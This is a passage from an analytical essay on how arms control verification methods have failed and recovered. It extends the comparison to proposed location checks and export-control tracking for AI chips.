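The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to get around this in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Both countries had plutonium and uranium that they no longer needed for weapons, some of it still in secret shapes. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they wanted a system for permanently placing this material under IAEA monitoring. Waiting until the material had been processed into a form that no longer revealed any weapon secrets (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*) would have been simpler, but until then inspectors would have had no assurance that it was staying out of new weapons.

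The proposed solution was an information barrier, a device that takes secret measurements but displays only an answer to an agreed question. For example:

1. The host places a closed container in front of radiation detectors.
2. A computer in a shielded box calculates whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as is typical of weapons material, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
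3. The box displays a green light for each "yes" and a red one for each "no".
4. The box erases the measurements, and it also shuts down if someone opens it.

The inspector never sees the spectrum or the exact mass. A green light proves only that the container holds enough plutonium of the right kind, so a lump of weapons plutonium that had never been in a warhead could pass the same test.

### Whose electronics?

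An information barrier works only if both sides trust it. The host fears a hidden memory or transmitter that would carry the secret data away. The inspector fears a hidden switch that would turn the light green for an empty container. Both fears are hard to remove because once the device has measured a warhead, the host will not want to let it leave the building, so the inspector cannot take it home and search it for tampering.

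One remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspector choose. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the host has doctored two or more, the inspector will take apart at least one of them. The host's best option is to doctor only one, which has a 1-in-10 chance of being picked for the measurement.

This calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise a doctored box, which is hard with modern electronics. Researchers have shown that a chipmaker can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. Standard optical inspection would not detect the change. If all ten boxes had the same undetectable flaw, choosing among them at random would not help.

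The Trilateral Initiative ended before it settled these questions. In September 2001 the American and Russian ministers responsible for nuclear energy met the head of the IAEA in Vienna to review its progress (IAEA 2001). Shea says the participants had made substantial progress on how to monitor the first facilities in each country, and that a 2000 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had called on them to finish the work. New leaders had since taken office in both countries, and they decided to declare the effort a success and end it.

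Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project, so he may be inclined to blame the politicians. He also acknowledges that some issues remained unresolved, so the equipment was not fully ready. Still, his account fits a loss of interest better than a technical failure. Governments put little effort into verification equipment until they want an agreement, and by the time the equipment works, they may no longer want one.

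Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries could test whether a state without them can help check a warhead's dismantlement without learning secrets. Their experts designed an information barrier together, using simple parts and a red and a green light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played the country with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. Designing a device together gives both sides a chance to understand every part, but the two governments were allies, so the exercise was easier than a real inspection between rivals.

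Academic researchers have tried to avoid the electronics altogether. In 2014 a group led from Princeton University proposed firing neutrons through a warhead at detectors that the host had preloaded with secret numbers of counts. The host chooses each number so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, for example about 1,000. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the host preloads the detector there with 700 counts. The inspector sees a uniform picture that contains no information about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at that point, the total is 1,150 and the picture is no longer uniform.

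The host might cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector tests both the suspect object and a reference warhead known to be genuine, and decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with each. A cheating host has a 1-in-2 chance of guessing correctly each time, and a 1-in-32 chance of doing so five times in a row. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there is no chip to sabotage. But the inspector still needs a reference warhead that is certainly genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile on active duty.

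Another group of researchers built an information barrier based on a processor from the 1970s. Its circuits are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope, and its makers almost certainly did not plan to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The processor is fast enough for inspecting warheads, but no treaty yet requires the United States or Russia to let inspectors measure a warhead before dismantling it. That option is not available for modern AI chips, and Baker thinks researchers still need to develop secure ways to inspect them that protect secrets.

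## What separated the failures that led to better methods from those that did not?

Sandia repaired its missile tag after a rival laboratory defeated it, but inspectors never used the tag. Seismologists overcame most of the weaknesses of the 1958 Geneva plan, and seismology became the main way to monitor nuclear tests. Whether scientists can repair a fault therefore does not fully explain what happens to a method. The table compares ten cases. Repair time runs from when specialists recognised the fault to when a remedy was in use or, if nobody adopted the method, ready for use.

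| Case | Kind of failure | Who diagnosed it | Could new data fix it? | Did leaders want an agreement? | What happened to the method and the agreement | Years until repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva network, 1958–59 | Too little sensitivity | US seismologists and a RAND physicist | Mostly | Yes, but not on the same terms | Seismology improved; partial ban in 1963 | About 10 |
| Soviet test yields, 1976–90 | Wrong calibration, false alarms | Seismologists inside and outside government | Yes | Washington opposed tighter limits | Corrected in stages; treaty ratified in 1990 | 12 for half the correction, over 20 for the rest |
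| CORRTEX, 1988 | Could not find secret tests | Physicists and seismologists | No | Yes, on the 150-kiloton limit | Used on one Soviet test in the 1988 joint experiment; included in the 1990 protocol but never used on a Soviet test under it | Never |
| Iraq, 1991 | Missed violation | Post-war inspectors | Only with wider access | Most governments did | New sampling and access rules; slow adoption | 6 |
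| Kara Sea tremor, 1997 | False alarm | Seismologists inside and outside government | Yes | The president did, many senators did not | Network grew; Senate rejected the treaty | Less than 3 months |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Predicted lack of sensitivity | US officials | Unknown | Most governments did, Washington did not | Never built; talks collapsed | Never |
| CargoScan, 1990 | Host refused its use | Soviet hosts | Not needed | Yes | Back in use; treaty survived | About 1 month |
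| START tags, 1988–92 | Open to deception | Livermore laboratory | Yes | Yes | Improved but unused; treaty signed without them | About 3 |
| Warhead information barriers, 1996–2002 | Neither side could fully trust the electronics | The designers | Partly | Interest faded | Research continued; no agreement | Not yet |
| IAEA metal seals, 2003 | Weak against tampering by a state | Outside security specialists | Yes | Agreements already in force | New seal from 2022 | About 20 |

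The failures took from a month to more than two decades to fix, and technical difficulty explains little of the difference. The United States could have corrected its yield formula on its own, but took over twenty years. Fixing CargoScan required two rival governments to agree, and they did so in weeks, while missiles waited at the gate and the factory ran up fines. Overestimating Soviet yields did the American government very little harm, so it had less reason to hurry.

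### Five possible explanations

Whether an error can be fixed matters. The Geneva experts had extrapolated from one explosion, and more explosions gave seismologists much of what they needed. But a fix did not guarantee that a technology would be used. Sandia fixed the missile tag, and governments still did without it. There is also some uncertainty that no instrument can resolve. *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, published by The Loop, points out that states can call very small tests "experiments", which turns disputes about definitions into disputes about intent.

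Independent experts were most useful when they had their own data. Academic seismologists could check the Pentagon's claims about the 1997 tremor against records from Finland, and the CIA withdrew the charge that it was a nuclear test within three months. In 1959, by contrast, governments had chosen the scientists on both sides, and Barth notes that senior American policymakers set their delegation's terms of reference only days before the talks. Independent experts were also right about the yield estimates but could not get them corrected quickly. They played little part in exposing Iraq's programme, which inspectors found using powers from the Security Council. Sometimes the data arrive only after political relations improve, as happened with the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, according to Chayes (2006).

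Funding explains the revival of seismology better than it explains the fate of the tags, which also had a generous sponsor. The Defense Department began its research programme on 2 September 1959 in response to the Berkner panel, and a funding order for the Air Force followed within weeks, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

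The difference may be that seismology had other users. Intelligence agencies wanted to know about foreign nuclear tests whether or not there was a treaty, and geologists wanted earthquake records. The IAEA likewise needs seals every year. Missile tags and information barriers had little use outside the agreements scientists designed them for, and CORRTEX lost its main use when testing stopped. CargoScan had no other users either, but its treaty was already in force. A method seems more likely to survive a failure if someone will need it next year regardless of how negotiations go.

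Legal authority helped the IAEA act before governments had agreed on the Additional Protocol. Baker says the agency took environmental samples and began to use an existing right to demand earlier information about the design of facilities. In the yield dispute, by contrast, the US government had complete authority over its own formula but was slow to use it.

Political will best explains CargoScan, where both governments wanted to keep one missile treaty and conclude another. It does not explain the Geneva case. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev all took political risks for a test ban and failed to get a full one, but seismology improved anyway. It is also unclear what produces political will. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to a New Books Network summary, that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's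 rise fits that argument, but the project on warhead information barriers ended after new leaders took office in both Washington and Moscow.

Even successful monitoring cannot save a treaty that a party has stopped keeping. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew because of the alleged breach. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate.

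The five explanations work better when applied to methods and agreements separately. Methods usually recovered when the error was fixable and someone had a lasting reason to pay for the repair. Agreements depended more on whether the governments that had to consent wanted them at the time. A technical repair alone did not save an agreement in any of the ten cases.

### Is verification a pretext?

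If fixing a monitoring method's faults does not rescue an agreement, those faults may not have been the real objection. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the yield dispute was really about whether the United States should stop developing warheads that needed underground tests. The Reagan and Bush administrations did not want to stop, and a long argument about the 150-kiloton limit kept attention away from stricter limits. In the 14 years between the limit taking effect and the treaty's ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. Meanwhile, the treaty became less important because missiles became more accurate and scientists got better at extrapolating yields, which made large tests matter less.

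Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues more broadly that how much verification is enough depends on beliefs about the rival's intentions and the usefulness of nuclear weapons, which evidence cannot settle. Opponents can therefore justify a political objection with technical claims that nobody can disprove. Her example is the American standard, which became stricter because the government's beliefs changed, not because the instruments had become worse. In the 1960s, an influential group of strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin considered verification "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant cheating or detect it in time to prevent harm. Reagan's officials demanded a much stricter "effective" verification because they thought even low-level cheating could give the Soviet Union an advantage.

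Gallagher also says that some Republican senators who opposed the test ban in 1999 would have supported it if a Republican administration had negotiated it, and that others privately wanted the United States to be free to test again.

Private motives are hard to check, but the argument does make predictions. If weak monitoring is the real objection, the same people should object to every weakly monitored treaty and should relent as monitoring improves. The record is mixed at best:

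- The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons had no verification methods of its own. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies could not confidently verify it without START's inspections, but expected Russia to comply because nuclear weapons are expensive to maintain.
- In 2010 opponents of New START, which did have inspections, said that verification was necessary but could not catch Russian cheating. A commentary in HuffPost calls the two positions mutually exclusive.
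- In 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry praised the test ban's verification system as one of the great accomplishments of the modern world, as Mackby (2014) reports in *The CTBT*. The United States still had not ratified the treaty.

Legislators can also be too attached to a verification method. According to Baker, some senators insisted that New START include the sharing of data from missile flight tests because it had been so prominent in START. The chief American negotiator thought the data were no longer needed to confirm compliance.

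One good reply to the charge of pretext is that a high standard for verification can come from honest distrust. In *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange on arms control verification, Ford argues that conservatives worry more about verification because they doubt that a treaty restrains anyone merely by making something illegal. Such distrust could even explain the change between 2002 and 2010, because someone who had come to distrust Russia more would have wanted more verification.

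The harm done by a mistake also varies. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* argues that the margin for error is quite small in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country facing thousands, but they would matter a great deal to one whose neighbour was supposed to have none. Uncertainty can also favour one side. Senators in the 1999 test ban debate had little doubt that the United States would comply, according to the same site's *Thinking about CTBT*, so they could reasonably object to a gap in monitoring that only a rival would exploit.

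Another honest objection is about what happens after detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. Better sensors would not fix this reluctance, and might strengthen the complaint by revealing more violations that go unpunished.

One way to tell whether a complaint about uncertainty is a pretext is to check whether the government making it tried to reduce the uncertainty. Eisenhower's government paid for research and proposed joint experiments, while Reagan's turned down chances to collect better seismic data in the Soviet Union. The biological weapons case falls in between, because the United States took part in an expert study and trial visits before rejecting the protocol. This evidence strongly supports the charge of pretext in the yield dispute, at least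 against the officials who turned down the chances to collect data, but supports it much less for 1959.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this literature puts too much weight on domestic politics. Two rivals could save money by agreeing to limit their arms, and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect wherever it liked. They argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors would also learn things that could help their own side in a war or an arms race. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there can be no agreement.

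Their model makes the minimum precise. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

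Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The expected profit from cheating is 4, so monitoring must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort. If only the weapon's value changes, and it doubles, the expected profit rises to 9 and the required chance of detection rises to 89 per cent. Suppose also that monitoring with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would expose so many military secrets that the inspecting country would rather attack. The two sides could then agree to ban the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one.

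Iraq after 1991 is their clearest example. The office that Saddam Hussein had charged with hiding his weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to its staff and to his palaces, but the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Monitoring from a greater distance could not replace this access. Chayes recalls that the American government mistook trucks in satellite images for mobile weapons laboratories.

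The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but later decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. It then proposed limiting access to one missile factory and using a sensor that could recognise banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. Gallagher, however, says that some of Reagan's officials asked for intrusive inspections because they were confident that Moscow would refuse. Both accounts can be true, because some officials may have meant the demand as a bluff, and the government may have recognised its drawbacks only when it seriously considered such inspections at home.

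Coe and Vaynman answer the domestic politics argument by saying that hawks are hard to satisfy only because the monitoring that would satisfy them usually reveals too much. This fits the biological weapons protocol and the measurement of warheads, where secrets were a large part of the problem. It fits the yield dispute badly, because distant seismometers reveal little except the size and location of an explosion, and by 1986 the Soviet Union was letting Americans install instruments near its main test site. Their argument does not explain the Senate's rejection of the test ban well either, since the monitoring stations already existed and senators were arguing about other things. Gallagher's explanation fits both cases better.

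The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results, but agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state may be punished even if it complies. The old yield formula produced more than a modest number of false alarms, even after the 1977 correction.

### Do disasters bring reform?

Iraq's secret programme was what political scientists call a "focusing event", a sudden disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. Baker quotes Rafael Grossi, some years before he became head of the IAEA, comparing its effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on safety and the effect of the 11 September 2001 attacks on security. Anyone could understand that inspectors had regularly visited a site where Iraq was secretly working towards a bomb.

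Most of the other failures were much harder to notice. A wrong constant in a classified formula causes no visible damage, and the research programme of 1959 followed a revised count of earthquakes. A disaster is evidently neither necessary for reform nor sufficient. Russia's admission about Sverdlovsk helped start talks on biological inspections, but the talks produced nothing. When Iraq's programme came to light, the IAEA had unused powers and a promising sampling technique, while the biological negotiators had no comparably convincing method. That may be why the discovery in Iraq led to reform and the Sverdlovsk admission did not, although two cases are thin evidence.

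### How much can ten cases show?

Five explanations that can each be true or false give 32 possible combinations, more than three times the number of cases. The explanations also overlap. After the Gulf War, the IAEA had a fixable problem, usable legal powers and strong political support all at once, so we can't tell how it would have done with only one of them.

The end of the Cold War makes this worse. CargoScan, CORRTEX, the missile tags, the discovery in Iraq and the settlement of the yield dispute all date from 1988 to 1992. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly, so almost anything else common in those years will look like a cause of success. It is also easy to infer political will from the result. Leaders who signed a treaty must have wanted it in some sense, so what they offered or paid for beforehand is better evidence.

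The table also leaves out methods that were abandoned before anyone tried them. Coe and Vaynman write that Britain resisted inspections of its forces between the world wars partly because they would reveal how few supplies it had. The great powers limited large warships, which they could count without inspectors, but never agreed on similar limits for armies and air forces, so the inspections those limits would have needed were never tried. If governments often abandon unpromising methods this early, the table overstates how often failure leads to repair. It also leaves out violations that nobody discovered, and the methods that missed them may never have been repaired.

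## How could AI chip verification fail in public, and what has gone wrong so far?

Location checks for AI chips have already gone further than mutual inspection of armies between the wars, which the great powers never tried. Nvidia announced its own system in December 2025, and Congress is considering a law that would require some kind of check on exported chips. Few people have relied on these checks yet, so most of the ways they could fail are still predictions.

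### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known position sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so if the whole connection runs through fibre, the limit shrinks to 1,000 km. Unlike the first limit, this one depends on an assumption about the connection. Microwave links carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so a smuggler who used one could keep the chip more than 1,000 km away and still return the reply within 10 milliseconds.

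Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, it is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, a Chinese city where market vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips.

| Round trip | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance through fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
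|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to compute its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Extra delay can only enlarge the area where the chip might be. It cannot make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Kuala Lumpur, because the reply would have to arrive sooner than light could bring it. A smuggler could slow the replies down until the area covered half of Asia, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats a suspiciously broad range of possible locations as a warning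 sign. Regulators can also narrow the area by using several servers, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

The timing is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. Remote attestation is meant to guarantee this. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. For each check, the server sends the chip a new random number to sign with that key, so nobody can reuse an old reply. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The chip can sign a report about its software in the same way. This works only if the secret key stays inside the chip.

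The method would be fairly cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, proposed it for export controls in 2024, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. New servers may not be necessary, because researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips using ordinary Google cloud servers. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

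### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found only pings and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It rejected inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation, such as GPS. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that these methods all fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability too. The security risk with video is that a company could stage the inspection or use AI to generate the pictures, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

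The study simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. This is a strong result, but all the scenarios come from one model, so a wrong assumption could affect them all. There is also little real data to test the model against. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, with perhaps 50 per cent of it undetected, or perhaps 90, so the true total could be twice what investigators have found or ten times as much.

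CSET concludes that regulators could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET says pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell an approved data centre from another across town. Even the country would not always be clear, since Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart. Pings also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when customers can rent one over the internet from anywhere.

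The study recommends starting with a trial period in which companies choose their own methods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could then make the best ones compulsory. CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the servers. Inspectors would then visit the places where the pings looked wrong.

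### Honest chips flagged as smuggled

A chip may fail a location check for innocent reasons. A damaged cable may send the chip's traffic on a long detour, the owner may switch the chip off for repairs, or the official record may be out of date after a legal sale. Because most chips are presumably where they should be, even a low rate of such errors could produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the government tracks a million chips and smugglers have taken 1 per cent of them. If the check flags 90 per cent of the smuggled chips and 2 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 9,000 smuggled chips and 19,800 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the alarms will be false.

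The wording of the Chip Security Act could add to the problem. The version Rehman quotes would require a report whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that remains unresponsive could therefore prompt a report even without other signs of smuggling. These reports would be less embarrassing if officials presented them as leads, as CSET does, rather than as evidence of a crime.

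Honest customers would bear most of the harm, while Nvidia and the Commerce Department would have to explain why they had suspected those customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of sales at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who has a similar worry that new licensing rules for chip exports to several countries could end up "vilifying an entire region". He was complaining about paperwork, not location checks, and said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get approval.

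### Smuggled chips reported as in place

In the opposite failure, a data centre in China turns out to be full of chips officially recorded as being in Malaysia. A journalist could easily explain this. The Commerce Department would look worst, along with any legislators who had said the system worked. Nvidia would also suffer if it had vouched for the customer.

This could happen because someone had deceived the system, which Voltgrid News says well-resourced adversaries might manage, or because nobody was checking yet. IAPS notes that pings reveal little during shipping and warehousing, because chips can't respond until they are installed. According to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. A shell company legally imports the chips into a third country, relabels them, sends them to China and then disappears. A ping system would detect a problem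 only when the chips failed to respond, and the company might be gone by then.

In a third version of this failure, a Chinese company would rent chips in an approved Malaysian data centre without smuggling any, and every location check would correctly show that the chips were in Malaysia. Many people would still see this as a failure of verification if they thought the checks were supposed to prevent China from using the chips' computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access to close this gap.

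### A security hole in the mechanism

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the keys that ping-based checks depend on. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. This is promising, but the tests were far from a trial on hundreds of thousands of chips held by smugglers.

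Physical access is a bigger problem for AI chip verification than for ordinary computer security. A bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre mainly has to worry about outsiders, but a smuggler owns the chip and can work on it in private for months. Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they leave seals in a building that their host controls.

If researchers found a security flaw that only helped smugglers, it would embarrass Nvidia and the supporters of compulsory checks. A flaw that let outsiders spy on honest customers or shut down their chips would be much worse, because a feature those customers had not asked for would have made them less secure. It would also appear to confirm what Chinese officials have been suggesting since 2025.

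### A deadline nobody can meet

Industry critics of the first version of the Chip Security Act said its 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that no such changes were necessary. A security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the key that location checks need. In one estimate, IAPS said the whole system could be ready in as little as six months. Both sides may be right, since a software update for existing chips is a much smaller job than new tamper-resistant hardware.

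The House committee's later version allows a year and requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Pings are one option, but Commerce could also accept periodic audits. Rehman points out that these need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The government might therefore meet the deadline with a weak check. Better mechanisms could take longer, perhaps until about four years after the law, because Commerce would have up to two years to assess them and another two to require them.

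If the deadline passed with nothing in place, Congress would appear to have ordered something impossible. Industry would be embarrassed too if it had privately said the job could be done.

### China's questions in 2025

The first public dispute over chip tracking began before Nvidia had a tracking product to sell. In 2025, after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The news site Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials warned the company against adding tracking features and against "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

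Nvidia answered that its chips had neither and that both were bad ideas, summing up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for it, quotes this slogan and agrees with it. It points to a clause that bars anyone from reading the law as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. The delay-based method does not need either of them, and it does not reveal the data a chip is processing.

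This makes the Chinese suspicions look weak as a technical objection to pings. China also had a commercial reason to voice them, because it wants its companies to depend less on foreign chips. But the suspicions did raise a real difficulty, since most buyers cannot check what is inside an Nvidia chip and it is hard to prove that a hidden feature does not exist. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products. The bill's opponents also worry that customers who dislike American tracking will buy from Huawei instead.

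Trust therefore broke down even though the technology was not known to have failed. The more firmly Nvidia told foreign customers that nobody could control their chips from outside, the harder it became for the company to tell Washington that it had smuggling under control.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reports that Nvidia again promised there was no kill switch when it introduced its location software in December 2025. The free service, now called Fleet Intelligence, lets data centre owners see where their chips are, monitor their condition and check for software tampering. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service assesses location from data the servers report and from communication delays.

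Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is far fewer than the estimated number smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers to check on deliveries. The announcement gave no starting date for the requirement and no list of the chips it would cover. Voltgrid News reports that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would leave out the H100.

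A more basic weakness is that Fleet Intelligence depends on cooperation from the customers the government might suspect. It lets customers verify the location of their own chips for government audits, so honest customers can use it to prove that they are honest. Nvidia could reduce the problem by refusing to supply neoclouds that do not take part, but not all smuggled chips pass through neoclouds. CSET's plan would instead have an independent organisation verify the chips' locations.

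The timing suggests that political pressure mattered at least as much as any new discovery. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Three days after the Fleet Intelligence announcement, he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators questioned him about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He told them, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

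The most embarrassing failure so far has been that of the ordinary export controls that location checks are supposed to strengthen. The government relied on licences, tips, intelligence and occasional visits. Justice Department indictments and investigative journalists have together revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows how many chips reached China undetected.

### The Chip Security Act

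Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The original bill required security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The White House's AI Action Plan gave the idea some support that July by calling on the government to explore location checks. But the administration was relaxing some export controls at the time, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubted that Washington would care about restricting China's access to chips for much longer.

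Congress evidently remains interested in the Chip Security Act. In July 2026 the bill was reportedly one of three chip measures in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House passed its own version of the defence bill a week later, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, first signalled support for the chip measures when he cleared them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, which Rehman expected that month. Congress almost always passes the annual defence bill, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the final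 text.

The industry has argued against it from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked for a thorough review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The association, to which Nvidia belongs, made its "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" objection in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster was the cosponsor who heard otherwise from Nvidia in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He said that in technical discussions the attitude of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it.

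Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account of a private conversation is not strong evidence on its own. But Nvidia has since made a location tool compulsory for some customers, which it would have been unlikely to do if the basic idea were infeasible. The objection that the technology is "untested" is fairer, because a service that helps willing customers look after their chips has not had to withstand a government or smuggling ring trying to defeat it. CSET's testing period would be a sensible response, although the industry might use it to delay compulsory checks.

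Foster also plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which the system would check before a chip could connect. This requirement would be much closer to the remote control that Nvidia says its chips don't have, and would make foreign buyers' suspicions easier to understand.

### Catching smugglers and checking on a rival

All of these measures enforce one country's export rules. The United States can impose them on American chip designers without asking China, and they can be useful even if they work badly. A check that found a third of the stolen chips, for example, might be a good investment. Feldgoise says preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

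Under a treaty, the United States and China would instead each need to determine whether the other was complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, treats verifiability as how far states can do this. Finding a third of the chips in a secret Chinese data centre might not reassure Washington, and Beijing would want to know about American data centres too. The two governments would also have to accept each other's evidence. Neither would likely trust a tracking service run by a company in the other country, especially one that the other government had first used against it.

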